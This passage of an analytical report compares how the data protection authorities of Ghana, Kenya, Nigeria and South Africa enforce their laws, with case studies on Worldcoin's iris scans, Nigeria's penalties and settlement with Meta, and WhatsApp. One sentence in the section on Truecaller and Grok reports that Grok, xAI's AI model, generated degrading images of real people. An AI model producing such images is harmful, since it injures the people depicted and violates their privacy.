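Arnold Kavaarpuo, the current executive director, opened the year of enforcement on 26 January by warning of fines and prison (Marfo, 2026, *2026 will be a year of enforcement*). On 2 March the communications minister, Samuel Nartey George, said he would soon issue a policy directive for the commission to fine organisations that had not registered or complied (News Ghana, 2026, *Ghana Issues Fines Warning as Data Enforcement Era Begins*).

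We doubt that directive could work, because a minister can tell the board what its priorities should be but cannot give it a power that the Act assigns to the courts. At most, George could use the directive to tell the commission to send more cases to prosecutors. We don't know whether he ever issued it.

The clearest result so far is in registrations. Graphic Online's *Ghana must protect its data sovereignty* (2026) reports that Kavaarpuo said in late October that the commission had registered more organisations in September 2026 than in all its previous years, and that it had concentrated on the public sector first. The article gives no number, so the total could still be small. The Act requires the commission to keep a public register, so it could easily publish a count.

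Another regulator may have helped. In June, Ghana's Securities and Exchange Commission's *Directive to All Capital Market Operators* (2026) made proof of registration with the data protection commission a condition of a licence from 11 July. A stockbroker cannot trade without a licence, so this condition enforces registration without a trial and at almost no cost to the data protection commission, but only in licensed industries.

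In August the commission received two pickup trucks for field visits, bought with its own income. It still worked from a single head office and hoped to open five regional offices by the end of the year, according to Acquah (2026), in *Data Protection Commission acquires vehicles to boost nationwide enforcement*. Kavaarpuo counted the lack of vehicles among the commission's significant difficulties, so it had been poorly equipped for field visits for more than half of the year of enforcement.

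By October, the names, signatures and financial assistance records of 1,964 Ghanaians evacuated from South Africa had become public. The commission called on opposition MPs, the foreign ministry and the media to protect the evacuees' information, according to Ghanaian Times' *Data Protection Commission calls for protection of Ghanaian evacuees’ privacy* (2026). A public appeal was a reasonable first step because it was quick. If the ministry had released the records unlawfully, the commission could also have served it with an enforcement notice, but we have no evidence that it served one.

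Earlier that month, Kavaarpuo had said enforcement was intensifying, according to Ghanamma's *Nearly GH¢10m lost to online fraud in six months* (2026). We cannot name any organisation that the commission fined, prosecuted or served with a notice in 2026.

### Which explanations for the delay hold up?

Weak sanctions help explain why the earlier campaigns achieved so little, but not why the declaration came in 2026, because the law was the same then as in 2012. I think the route to court matters more than the size of the fines, since a manager who risks arrest has a good reason to register even if the fine is only $250.

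Another Ghanaian regulator, the Cyber Security Authority, can impose fines itself under a 2020 law, without a prosecutor. In 2026 it fined the Office of the Registrar of Companies, a state body, 240,000 cedis (about $20,000) for ignoring two directives, the first issued that June. It also fined the office's contractor 120,000 cedis for working without a licence, according to Graphic Online's *Office of Registrar of Companies and service provider fined GH¢360,000 for cybersecurity* (2026). The fine on the state office was 400 times the one on the Golden Tulip's manager. The authority and the Data Protection Commission may also differ in money and staff, and we don't know whether the office paid, but the case shows that a Ghanaian regulator can penalise the state quickly when it has the legal power.

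Members of Parliament disagreed about this in March, in a debate after a statement by Bandim (2026), who chairs the committee on information and communications. Patrick Yaw Boamah wanted to reform the Act. Hamza Adam thought Ghana already had enough laws and the problem was enforcing them. Both have a point, because the Act sends every fine through the criminal courts, which makes it harder to enforce.

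Former director Adusei-Poku told GhanaWeb that she "did not prioritise enforcement immediately" because organisations and the public did not understand the law (*Patricia Adusei-Poku shares the hard truth behind Ghana’s privacy laws enforcement*, 2026). She also said that the Act did not fully support extensive prosecutions. Educating first made sense in 2015, but it is a weaker explanation by 2023, when the organisations that the police raided had already received several letters from the commission.

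Kavaarpuo has also blamed low awareness. According to Acquah, he said that some institutions learned of the commission's mandate only when enforcement began. If so, a few well-publicised cases in the early years might have taught organisations more than seminars did. Still, the choice to educate first fits the timing. The commission estimates that its 2025 awareness campaign reached 25 million people, and it trained more than 800 data protection officers that year. After that, a new director could reasonably announce a change of approach.

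There is little evidence that ministers obstructed enforcement. We know of no minister who blocked a case, and in 2026 the minister demanded fines. Political control may still matter when the offender is a public body, because the commission would have to rely on the Attorney-General, a member of the government, to prosecute the head of a ministry. The commission named state hospitals in 2017, but we know of no public official who has stood trial under the Act.

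The commission's dependence on fees would better explain what it enforced than why it waited. An unregistered organisation that registers under threat pays a fee, which gives a commission short of money a reason to pursue it. Of the ten organisations in the 2023 raids, eight were accused of having no registration. The other two, the lender Quick Credit and a company called Kab-fam, were accused of mistreating people's data.

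### What the 2025 bill would change

The Ministry of Communications' *Data Protection Bill, 2025* would replace the commission with a Data Protection Authority that can impose fines directly. The dollar amounts below use the same rate of 12 cedis to the dollar.

| | 2012 Act | 2025 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial directives | On matters of policy | In writing, on policy, but not on specific technical or operational matters |
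| Funds | Parliament, donations, own income, other approved money | The same four sources |
| Renewal of registration | Every two years | Every year |
| Failing to register | Court fine of up to $250, two years in prison, or both | Direct penalty of $2,000 to $100,000 |
| Ignoring an enforcement notice | Court fine of up to $150, one year in prison, or both | Court fine of up to $10,000, one year in prison, or both |
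| Breaches with no penalty of their own | Court fine of up to $5,000, ten years in prison, or both | Direct penalty of $50,000 to $100,000 |

The bill's limit on directives is an improvement. A minister could still tell the authority to concentrate on hospitals, but an order to drop a case against a particular hospital would probably be barred as operational. The bill also declares the authority free from government direction. However, the clause on directives applies "notwithstanding subsection 5", and it has no subsection 5. If the drafters meant clause 5, which guarantees independence, a policy directive would override that guarantee. The president could still remove board members by letter.

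The bill again guarantees the authority no minimum funding. It would probably make the authority more dependent on fees, because organisations would renew their registration twice as often and register their branches and subsidiaries separately. Government departments could not sign most contracts involving personal data with unregistered firms. The authority would also license private compliance firms, as Nigeria's does.

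The direct penalties would remove the main obstacle to enforcement, but the amounts are poorly matched to the size of the offender and the seriousness of the offence. A small school that broke a rule with no specific penalty would owe at least $50,000, while the largest technology company in the world would owe no more than $100,000. Courts in Kenya and South Africa have already halved much smaller fines on first offenders. Punishing someone for ignoring an enforcement notice would still require a prosecution, and the fine would be at most a tenth of the maximum for not registering, although ignoring a notice is usually more deliberate.

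Under another clause of the bill, if the authority assessed an organisation at someone's request and found a breach, it would have to order the organisation to "cease business operations" immediately. Under the 2012 Act, the organisation is ordered only to stop processing personal data. The bill also refers anyone appealing against a penalty to section 89, which covers licence transfers, although the review procedure is in clause 95. Mistakes like these are easy to fix before a bill passes, and doing so could avoid expensive court disputes.

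The bill is not yet law. In March 2026 News Ghana reported that a new bill was still being drafted, and in late October Kavaarpuo described the Act as under review. He said the new law would require large data processors to appoint compliance officers. The 2025 text requires an officer at every data controller, so the draft may have changed since the ministry published it.

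## What happened when these authorities confronted foreign technology companies?

Kenya made Worldcoin, a project that paid people to have their irises scanned, stop scanning and delete the scans, but it took a lawsuit by five civil society groups. In Nigeria, two agencies imposed penalties totaling $252.8 million on Meta. The data protection commission dropped its order in a settlement, and Meta was still negotiating with the consumer agency in September 2026. South Africa's regulator ordered WhatsApp, which Meta owns, to comply with POPIA, but had not announced a fine by that month. We know of no comparable case in Ghana.

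### Worldcoin's first two years in Kenya

Worldcoin photographs people's faces and irises with a device called the Orb to give each person a digital identity that nobody else can claim. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, has an American and a German company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is a co-founder. In Kenya, people who signed up got cryptocurrency tokens worth about 7,000 shillings ($50). Worldcoin began collecting data there as early as 31 May 2021, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

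The Kenyan office said in evidence to the High Court of Kenya that it found out in March 2022, ten months later. On 19 April it asked the American company for its legal basis and safeguards. The company asked for more time, replied on 6 May, and sent a data protection impact assessment in June. The office found the assessment unclear about contracts, consent and the legal basis. On 23 June it told the company to restrict its processing of data from people in Kenya for 60 days, or until the company had shown a clear lawful basis.

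The company stopped sign-ups at the Orb but refused to block its app, because it thought a 60-day delay was disproportionate. On 14 September its lawyers told the office that processing would go ahead. The judge later called this "utter defiance", but 60 days from 23 June ended on 22 August, so the company could have argued that the restriction had already lapsed. An order lasting until the company proved its case would have ruled out that argument.

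The day after that email, the office issued the German company a two-year registration certificate. It registered the American company in April 2023. Although registration does not mean approval, granting it to a company that had just rejected an instruction sent an odd signal.

On 30 May 2023 the office ordered both companies to stop collecting sensitive data immediately and to prove within 14 days that people had given valid consent. The American company replied that facial images were not sensitive data and that its contract with users was a lawful basis. Worldcoin launched publicly in July anyway and, according to CIPIT, registered more than 350,000 Kenyans within a week, a quarter of its customers worldwide. If all of them took the tokens, Worldcoin gave away about 2.45 billion shillings' worth, nearly three times the office's budget for 2024/25.

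By then the office had been writing to the company for 15 months. It warned the public on 28 July. On 2 August it opened a formal investigation and issued a joint statement with the Communications Authority. The government suspended Worldcoin's operations that month and set up a multi-agency taskforce. The office cancelled the registrations on 5 September and issued an enforcement notice the next day. Ignoring an enforcement notice is a crime, which may not be true of ignoring a letter, but we know of no earlier notice in the case.

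In October the office issued a 34-page determination that both Tools for Humanity companies had broken the Data Protection Act, according to JURIST's *Office of Data Protection Commissioner finds WorldCoin violated data protection regulations* (2023). It had also asked the High Court for orders to secure the data while the investigations continued. The companies opposed the request, partly because a similar case was already before the court, according to a ruling published by Kenya Law (2024).

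### The lawsuit over the iris scans

Katiba Institute, which had stopped the roll-out of the Huduma Card, brought that similar case to the High Court on 25 August 2023 with the Law Society of Kenya and three other organisations.

Tools for Humanity and its partners argued that the groups should have gone to the data protection office first, that people had taken part voluntarily, and that the June 2022 assessment met the law. Late in the case they added that they had not been properly served outside Kenya. Their Kenyan agent, Platinum De Plus, said it had only done marketing.

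Judge Roselyne Aburili rejected these arguments on 5 May 2025. She found that the groups had no complaints procedure to use, because only people whose own data are at stake can complain to the office. She also found that the foreign companies had given up any objection about service by fighting the case through a Kenyan law firm without protest. The finding on service applies to companies that appear in court to defend themselves, so a company with no agent or lawyer in Kenya would have been harder to sue.

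Aburili also held that the companies had no adequate impact assessment, that the tokens had undermined people's consent, and that nobody had shown that the transfers abroad were lawful. She gave the companies seven days to destroy the biometric data under the data commissioner's supervision. They may not collect more without a proper assessment or by using cryptocurrency to induce consent, so Worldcoin could return if it changed its methods.

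The seven days ended on 12 May 2025. The office confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months later, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). The companies may have deleted the data well before then. Katiba Institute welcomed the outcome.

We can't tell how thoroughly the office checked that Worldcoin had deleted the data. Kagonye (2026), in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*, quotes the office's confirmation that the company "has deleted all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens", but the quoted sentence doesn't include how the office verified this. It also mentions only citizens, although the court order covered everyone scanned in Kenya. That may just be loose wording. An independent auditor's list of the servers, backups and contractors searched would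 be much better evidence, because the data had left the country and someone could have copied it.

Deletion may also have come too late to undo any use of the scans to train software. Tools for Humanity had described the first phase of its project to the office as a field test or "Machine Learning Phase". If the company trained its recognition software on images of Kenyans' irises, any resulting improvement would remain after the images were deleted.

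We know of no fine against the companies. A fine would have been almost meaningless, because Kenya caps fines at one per cent of turnover and the German company's lawyers had told the office in September 2022 that it had no revenue. The companies' main losses were the Kenyan market and the data.

### The consumer agency's $220 million penalty

Nigeria brought two cases against Meta. The larger penalty came from the Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), which investigated WhatsApp's updated privacy policy jointly with the Nigerian data protection commission for 38 months.

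The consumer agency's own account, FCCPC (2025), dates the start of the investigation to 2020. *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), an analysis by the freedom of expression group ARTICLE 19, gives May 2021, which is 38 months before the final order of July 2024. The data protection commission was created only in 2023, so earlier bodies must have done its share of the work before then.

The joint approach let Nigeria treat a privacy problem as a consumer problem too. People who dislike WhatsApp's terms can't easily switch to another service if everyone they know uses WhatsApp, so competition law is relevant to whether their consent is meaningful. The consumer agency also had its own statute and an existing tribunal to hear appeals, while the data protection body was still getting established.

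In April 2024 Meta proposed ways to resolve the concerns, but the agency judged them inadequate. In July it found that Meta and WhatsApp had discriminated against and exploited Nigerians, imposed the $220 million penalty, and ordered them to change their practices. The penalty was about 19 times the estimated yearly value of Nigeria's data protection industry.

Meta and WhatsApp appealed on 22 grounds and called the agency's orders impractical and unclear, according to Legit.ng's *WhatsApp, Meta To Pay $220 Million Fines As Tribunal Dismisses Appeal*. Babatunde Irukera, who had run the agency for most of the investigation, led the agency's legal team. On 25 April 2025 the Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal upheld the penalty and almost all the findings. It held that the agency could act on privacy even where another regulator is responsible, and that it had given the companies ample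 opportunity to respond. The tribunal struck out one order because it had no legal basis and added $35,000 for the cost of the investigation.

The ruling on fair hearing was valuable because other regulators have lost large cases on that point. In June 2026 the Federal High Court in Lagos struck down a 60 billion naira (about $43 million) penalty that Nigeria's advertising regulator had imposed on Facebook's Nigerian company. The court held that the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria* (2026).

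The tribunal gave Meta 60 days to pay. WhatsApp said it would seek a stay and appeal again, Nairametrics reported. In September 2026, well over a year after the deadline, Meta was negotiating an out-of-court settlement with the agency, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026). That suggests Meta had not paid in full. The penalty has survived one appeal, but Nigeria may collect much less than $220 million.

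### The data protection commission's $32.8 million settlement

The Nigerian commission opened its own investigation of Meta on 20 September 2023, while the joint investigation was still running. It examined how Meta used the data of more than 60 million Nigerians, especially for behavioural advertising, which targets people based on what they do online. After 17 months of letters and meetings, the commission ordered Meta on 18 February 2025 to change its practices and pay $32.8 million. The payment was about 60 times the commission's fine on MultiChoice, the pay-television company.

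Meta went to the Federal High Court in Abuja and argued that the commission had denied it a fair hearing. On 4 March Judge James Omotosho refused to suspend the orders while the case went on. The commission argued that the court had no jurisdiction. On 3 October, the day the court was due to give its decision, the two sides announced that they would settle. Babatunde Bamigboye, the commission's head of legal affairs and enforcement, and Anna Benckert, a Meta vice president, signed the agreement on 30 October. The court adopted it on 3 November.

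The terms stayed secret for months, until the newspaper Premium Times obtained certified copies. The comparison below comes from its article, which allAfrica republished as *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026).

| Subject | Orders of February 2025 | Settlement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural advertising | Get users' express consent immediately | Rely on an appropriate lawful basis |
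| Sending data abroad | Stop unless the commission approves | Have safeguards for transfers |
| Data on people who don't use Meta's services | Stop collecting it from users | Not specifically addressed |
| Impact assessment | Cover human rights and democracy | Meet the Act's existing requirements |
| Warning users about risks | Link to educational videos | Not included |
| Money | $32.8 million | The commission's legal fees |

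Meta conceded very little. It admitted no wrongdoing and promised its "best endeavours" to improve. The Act already required most of what it promised, as the data protection lawyer Iliya-Ezekiel Ndatse told the newspaper.

The commission disputes part of this account. Its spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, said that Meta had paid some of the money to the government and that the rest became joint projects, according to BusinessDay's *Meta penalty slashed as Nigeria opts for reform over revenue* (2026). He did not disclose how much Meta had paid. The settlement terms that Premium Times described include no such payment, though the two sides could have agreed to one separately.

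The commission's revenue figures give a rough upper limit on how much of the $32.8 million penalty Meta could have paid it in 2025. At 1,400 naira to the dollar, the penalty is about 46 billion naira. The commission reported 4.99 billion naira in compliance revenue for all of 2025, so even if all of it came from Meta, it would cover only 11 per cent of the penalty. Meta might have paid later or into a different government account, and a receipt would show whether it did.

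The joint projects include privacy campaigns on Facebook in early 2026, a translation of the Act into local languages, and the two-year programme that began in June. The programme also covers research and the training of data protection officers and licensed compliance firms, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). These projects may be useful to Nigerians, but none limits what Meta does with their data.

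The settlement bars the commission from enforcing the February orders or opening new proceedings about the same matters, which gives Meta considerable protection for its past conduct. When the commission launched the programme, it said that nothing in the settlement limits its statutory powers, but this is true only of future breaches.

The commission had a defensible reason to settle. No court had yet ruled on whether it could impose a large fine, and a defeat could have threatened all its other fines. The advertising regulator's defeat eight months later shows that the risk was real. But settling had serious drawbacks, and secrecy made them worse because other companies and the public could not judge the deal. An association of data privacy lawyers has threatened to sue, claiming that the commission had no authority to negotiate the penalty.

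### Nigerian users take Meta to court

A civil society group has since won a ruling on some of the questions the commission settled. In January 2026 the Laws and Rights Awareness Initiative and five users sued Meta in the High Court of Lagos State over behavioural advertising on Facebook and Instagram. The court gave judgment on 25 September, 254 days later (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*).

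Meta argued that its terms of service are a contract and that profiling users is necessary to perform it, but Justice A.F. Pokanu held that Meta had no lawful basis for profiling the applicants and had transferred their data abroad without authority. The commission had made similar findings in February 2025 and then set them aside.

The applicants had asked for $200 million and got $100,000 to share, with the split unspecified. The more important order gave Meta eight weeks, until 20 November, to bring its Nigerian operations into line with the Act and file a sworn statement that it had done so. Someone would still need to check that the statement was true. We don't know whether Meta filed it or appealed.

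Private lawsuits are an unreliable substitute for a regulator. In the same month, a court in Imo State dismissed a woman's $25 million privacy suit against Meta because she had not produced enough evidence (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Imo*). An ordinary user can't see how Meta's systems handle her data, whereas the commission can demand the documents that show it. The commission spent 17 months investigating but gave up the orders that resulted.

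### Did the threat to leave Nigeria work?

In court papers that became public about a week after the tribunal's ruling, Meta said it "may be forced to effectively shut down" Facebook and Instagram in Nigeria to avoid enforcement. Dawn's *Facebook could be shut in Nigeria, Meta warns* also quotes Meta's objection that the data protection commission had ignored the privacy settings Meta offers users.

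The consumer agency, which had received a similar warning from WhatsApp, responded on 3 May 2025 in *Quitting Nigeria Does Not Absolve Meta of Liability* (FCCPC, 2025). It called the warning "a calculated move aimed at inducing negative public reaction". The agency was right that Meta would still owe the money if it left Nigeria, but the money would be much harder to collect.

Meta did not leave. The data protection commission settled six months later and dropped its demand to approve transfers of data abroad. Meta would probably have found that the hardest order to obey, because it runs its services from servers in other countries. The commission may have yielded to Meta's threat to leave, or it may have worried about losing on fair-hearing grounds. The consumer agency was still standing by its penalty against Meta 16 months later, at least as a basis for negotiation.

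I think agencies should expect such threats and plan for them when they write orders. An order that would interrupt a popular service gives the company a chance to turn its users against the regulator. The agency could phase in that order over a year or so and enforce the others immediately.

### South Africa's dispute with WhatsApp

South Africa's regulator also objected to the privacy policy that WhatsApp announced in January 2021. WhatsApp had a separate policy for Europe, and the regulator said South Africans would get weaker protection, although POPIA resembles European law. In March 2021 the regulator told WhatsApp that it needed prior authorisation to use people's phone numbers for a new purpose and link them to data held by other Facebook companies. POPIA requires this authorisation for "unique identifiers", and the two sides disagreed over whether the rule applied.

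The regulator could do little more at the time, because organisations had until the end of June 2021 to comply with POPIA. It issued an enforcement notice only in September 2024, three and a half years after its first objection.

The regulator had announced six fines by September 2026, none of them against WhatsApp. This is weak evidence about the outcome, because WhatsApp may have complied in time, appealed or settled. The best evidence would be a comparison of WhatsApp's current terms for South Africans with those from 2021 and with its European terms, which anyone could make online.

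South Africa's regulator had less leverage than Nigeria's authorities. Its maximum fine is about 1/370 of the Nigerian consumer agency's penalty, and WhatsApp could easily spend more on an appeal than the regulator budgets for legal services in a year. We know of no joint investigation with South Africa's competition authorities, though one might have brought in more money and lawyers.

### Truecaller, Grok and Ghana

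The South African regulator has also opened an inquiry into Truecaller, a Swedish app that identifies unfamiliar phone numbers by name and flags suspected spam callers. Such an app can hold the details of people who have never installed it, and it is unclear how they could have consented. Nigeria's commission raised a similar concern about Meta's data on non-users, then dropped it in the settlement. We know of no finding on Truecaller so far.

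Grok, xAI's AI model, is a harder case for these authorities. In 2026, the South African regulator named Grok's degrading images of real people as a new challenge, but we know of no enforcement notice or penalty against xAI from any of the four authorities.

Existing data protection law may well cover some of these images, since Kenya's office has repeatedly awarded compensation to people whose pictures a company used without consent. If a Kenyan complained about being depicted by Grok, the office would have to decide whether xAI or the user who requested the image was responsible and, if it was xAI, find a way to make a company in the United States pay.

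As far as we know, Ghana's commission has never taken formal action against a foreign technology company. This is not surprising, since the commission cannot issue fines itself and has struggled to get even local hospitals and hotels to register.

### Who supplied what the authorities lacked?

The table applies the five-step test to the cases. It treats the two Nigerian penalties separately, because a different agency imposed each of them.

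| Case | Learned of the problem | Got the facts | Made a finding | Consequence survived and was carried out | Conduct changed | Who supplied the missing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldcoin, Kenya | Yes, after ten months | Enough to rule | Yes | Deletion, under a court order; no known fine | Scanning stopped; only the office has confirmed deletion | Civil society groups, the High Court and other state agencies |
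| WhatsApp, Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes | Survived one appeal; no confirmed payment | Unknown | The consumer agency |
| Facebook and Instagram, Nigeria | Yes | Enough to rule | Yes, then set aside | No; the size of any payment is secret | No clear evidence | Later, a civil society group and a Lagos court |
| WhatsApp, South Africa | Yes | Enough for a notice | Yes | No known fine | Unknown | None known |
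| Truecaller, South Africa | Yes | Inquiry opened | None known | None known | Unknown | None known |
| Grok, all four countries | Yes, in South Africa | Unknown | None known | None known | Unknown | None known |

Authorities abroad may have helped without taking part in any of these cases. Ndatse told Premium Times that the privacy notices and consent options Nigerians see on Meta's services are part of a global system shaped by stricter regulators, such as those in Europe. Decisions made elsewhere therefore give Nigerians some protection, but Meta chooses how much. WhatsApp's separate European policy shows that a company can keep better terms for people whose regulators demand them.

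The Kenyan office's letters to Tools for Humanity did not prevent the mass scanning of July 2023, but they became some of the most important evidence in the lawsuit. The judge wrote that the office's detailed account and supporting evidence had persuaded her that the companies broke the law. Katiba Institute could bring the case without being a data subject, but it could not compel Tools for Humanity to explain its legal basis in writing. The office could, and it had kept the replies. Its staff did not need to take an Orb apart to show that the consent was invalid.

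## Which institutional designs went with real oversight?

None of the four designs worked well against every kind of target. Kenya's free complaints system produced by far the most rulings against local firms. In South Africa, Parliament chooses the regulator's members and only Parliament can vote them out. That regulator is the only one of the four known to have fined public bodies. Against foreign companies, the best results came when a court or a larger regulator joined in. Ghana's commission has the oldest law and the weakest record, and the most direct explanation is that it cannot impose fines.

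### The designs side by side

| | Ghana | Kenya | Nigeria | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the head | President | President, with the National Assembly's approval | President, on the minister's recommendation | President, on the National Assembly's recommendation |
| Who can remove the leaders | President, by letter (board members) | Apparently the minister, on fixed grounds | President, on the minister's recommendation (council members) | National Assembly, by a vote on fixed grounds |
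| Who can give directions | Minister, on policy | Nobody, but the minister makes regulations | Minister, on policy | Nobody |
| Main source of money | Unknown | Treasury grant, through a ministry | Fees and penalties, on paper | Government grant |
| Can it fine a first breach? | No, only a court can | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Must it deal with every complaint? | Yes, with no set deadline | Yes, within 90 days | No | No, it can drop trivial or old ones |
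| Private auditors | Proposed in the 2025 bill | For some audits | For every yearly return | None known |
| Joint work with stronger regulators | Securities regulator | Communications regulator | Consumer agency | None known |

Kenya has weaker safeguards for dismissing its data commissioner than for appointing one. Under the Data Protection Act, anyone can ask the Public Service Commission to remove the commissioner for incompetence, gross misconduct or a few other reasons. The Public Service Commission investigates and makes a recommendation to the minister for information technology, whose ministry also passes on the grant to the data commissioner's office. Parliament votes on the commissioner's appointment but has no stated role in a dismissal.

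In Nigeria, the minister can issue directives to the data protection authority. Juma and Faturoti (2025) write in *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* that ministers in both countries have this power, but the parts of Kenya's Act that create, fund and empower its data protection office do not include it. Kenya's minister can make regulations on matters such as fees.

Kenya's Act also lets the commissioner delegate any power to another regulator created by an Act of Parliament, which could help a small office a great deal. For example, a financial regulator could handle complaints about lenders, which have taken up much of the office's time. We know of no such delegation so far.

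### How far each authority got

Each score below is the number of steps of the five-step test that the authority has completed in at least one known case. Failing to register does not count as a case, because a registered company can still misuse people's data. A fine that a company paid without appealing counts as one that survived. A change in conduct counts only if it went beyond a single complaint and someone outside the authority can confirm it.

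| | Domestic firms | The state | Foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 4: courts upheld some awards, and the office collected some fines | 2: it audited public bodies but published no findings | 3 alone, 5 with help: a court ordered Worldcoin to delete its scans |
| Nigeria | 4: several firms paid penalties, but no court has tested a large one | 1: it knows that few public bodies comply | 3: it made findings against Meta, then set them aside |
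| South Africa | 4: one laboratory company paid a small fine | 4: one public body paid, and a court upheld half of another's fine | 3: it issued an order to WhatsApp, with no known result |
| Ghana | 1: it accused two firms of mistreating data, with no known verdict | 1: it knew of the leak of evacuees' records, but we know of no notice | 0: no known case |

Several of these scores could easily change. Nigeria would get 2 for the state if someone confirmed that the commission has carried out the security audits of ministries described in one very favourable article. Kenya's 5 depends on the office being right that Worldcoin deleted everything.

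The scores measure how far each authority's best case got but not how often it acts, which is why three authorities tie on domestic firms. Kenya's office had issued 134 enforcement notices by January 2026, or 2.4 per million people. South Africa's regulator has issued 11 known notices, or about 0.17 per million, so Kenya's rate is roughly 14 times higher. The true gap is probably smaller, because under South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013*, the report that ends an assessment has the same status as an enforcement notice, and the regulator rarely publicises these reports.

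The authorities rank differently by fines. According to Juma and Faturoti, Kenya's office issued more determinations in 2023 than any other authority in Africa, but its fines for the year came to only about $124,700. Angola's authority fined a single company, Africell, $150,000. Nigeria's fines that year came to more than 350 million naira. South Africa's only fine that year was $279,000, but it was the one against the justice department, which is still fighting it in court. Ranking by the size of fines would put that unpaid fine above dozens of rulings for people whose data a company had misused.

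### Kenya's remedies and Ghana's register

Ghana's legal duty to complainants is almost as strong as Kenya's. The *Data Protection Act, 2012* requires the commission to investigate any complaint and decide it in the way it considers fair, but sets no deadline. Nearly all of the commission's known cases are about organisations that failed to register, so the duty to investigate evidently had little effect on its work.

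Kenya's law gives complainants two advantages that this duty does not. They can win money from the company without going to court, which makes complaining worth the trouble. They can also hold the office to its ninety-day limit, as the two law partners did when the High Court threw out a late decision. Each complaint also brings the office a witness and usually some evidence, such as a screenshot of a message. When Ghana's commission pursues an unregistered hotel, it gets a registration fee and a form but learns little about what the hotel does with its guests' data.

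Nigeria's law shows that the power to award compensation is not enough either. The Act lets the commission order a company to compensate a victim or to account for the profits it made from the violation. But it provides only that the commission "may" investigate a complaint, so the commission can decline to. We know of no compensation order it has published.

Juma and Faturoti describe a Nigerian borrower they call FredFide, who defaulted on a loan. The lender threatened to shame him, got into his phone and sent out confidential information about him. The commission called the company to a meeting, where it denied being a lender or having any link to the phone numbers. The commission should give its decision within 45 days of such a meeting, but no rule fixes how soon after a complaint the meeting must take place. Kenya's office has a deadline for handling complaints, so a borrower there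 would know when it was late.

Differences in the law cannot fully explain the contrast between Kenya and Ghana. Ghana's commission has not published how many complaints it receives, so it may have settled many of them quietly. If it has received very few, people may not know it exists, and in that case a deadline would not help.

The proposed reform in Ghana would put even more weight on registration. APDIGH's critical analysis, *Data Protection Commission (Amendment) Bill*, warns that penalties of up to 100,000 penalty units for failing to register would hold back start-ups. This objection matters because the five-step test counts enforcement as a success and ignores its cost to small firms. Penalties that large would be easier to justify for misusing data than for failing to register.

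### Nigeria's returns and South Africa's orders

Nigeria's very large filing system has not visibly led to more enforcement than in South Africa. Nigeria's commission has more than 38,000 organisations on its register and receives thousands of audits, and it had reported 11 significant enforcement actions by February 2026. South Africa's regulator works through a few dozen investigations at a time and has issued 11 known enforcement notices. The two counts cover different kinds of action, and a company may also fix a fault because it has to file an audit.

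The two authorities differ more in whom they pursued. At least six of South Africa's 11 notices went to public bodies, including the police, while every Nigerian penalty with a named recipient was against a company. One reason may be that Nigeria's commissioner depends on the minister and the president for the job and any second term. Another may be the fee system, since a commission that relies on filing fees has little to gain from auditing a ministry that is slow to pay them.

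South Africa's method has the advantage that outsiders can judge it. Judges said publicly that the school results order was badly prepared. The Nigerian commission's settlements may contain equally serious mistakes, but nobody outside can check. South Africa's regulator therefore looks worse than Nigeria's partly because its cases reach court, where its defeats are public.

South Africa's Enforcement Committee reviewed the school results order, but the court still found no empirical evidence behind it. In Kenya one commissioner decides alone, and most of the office's known defeats were over matters such as deadlines. A committee can slow an authority down without catching the mistake that loses the case, so having one matters less than what it checks.

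### Does legal independence go with enforcement?

In *Independence of Data Protection Authorities in Africa*, Abdulrauf compares African laws with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has the most detailed rules on independence. He looks at how each law deals with appointments, terms of office, dismissal, resources and outside interference. He classes South Africa's law as the most elaborate, Kenya's as moderate and Ghana's as minimalist. Ghana's Act never mentions the commission's independence. He does not put Nigeria in a category.

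His ranking matches the scores for oversight of the state, where South Africa has 4, Kenya 2 and Ghana 1. This makes sense, because an authority needs protection most when it investigates the people who could dismiss it. But three countries can be ranked in only six ways, so a match would happen by chance one time in six. The ranking does not hold for oversight of domestic firms, since Kenya's office has issued many more orders than South Africa's regulator even though Kenya's law gives its office less protection.

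Researchers also disagree about what makes an authority independent. Abdulrauf sees the role of Kenya's Public Service Commission as the main threat to the data commissioner's independence, because he regards the commission as part of the executive. Juma and Faturoti consider the appointment process transparent and a source of strength. The case for their view is that open competition makes it harder for a president to install a loyalist. The commission's role in staffing and dismissals is a better reason for concern than the appointment process.

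Gbenga Sesan, who leads the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, takes a stricter view of funding. Abdulrauf quotes him as saying, "If you get your money from the ministry, you have no power." Kenya's weak record against the state fits this view, but South Africa's regulator was still a branch of the justice department when it imposed its first fine, on that same department. Parliament's control over the jobs of the regulator's members may have mattered more than how the regulator was funded, or the members may have been unusually determined.

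### Do budget and staff predict enforcement?

The EU's GDPR requires each government to give its data protection authority the people, money, premises and technical resources it needs to work effectively. The authority must also have its own public budget and be able to choose its own staff.

The EU can take a government to court if its data protection authority is not independent enough. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled against Austria because its authority was too closely tied to the Federal Chancellery, and in 2014 it ruled against Hungary for ending the supervisor's term early. These judgments, which Abdulrauf summarises, were about legal independence, so they are not evidence of whether a better-funded authority completes more cases.

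No African body has a comparable power to take Kenya to court over late funding from its treasury. The African Union's convention on data protection requires member states to set up independent authorities, but only 15 countries had ratified it by 2024, according to Juma and Faturoti.

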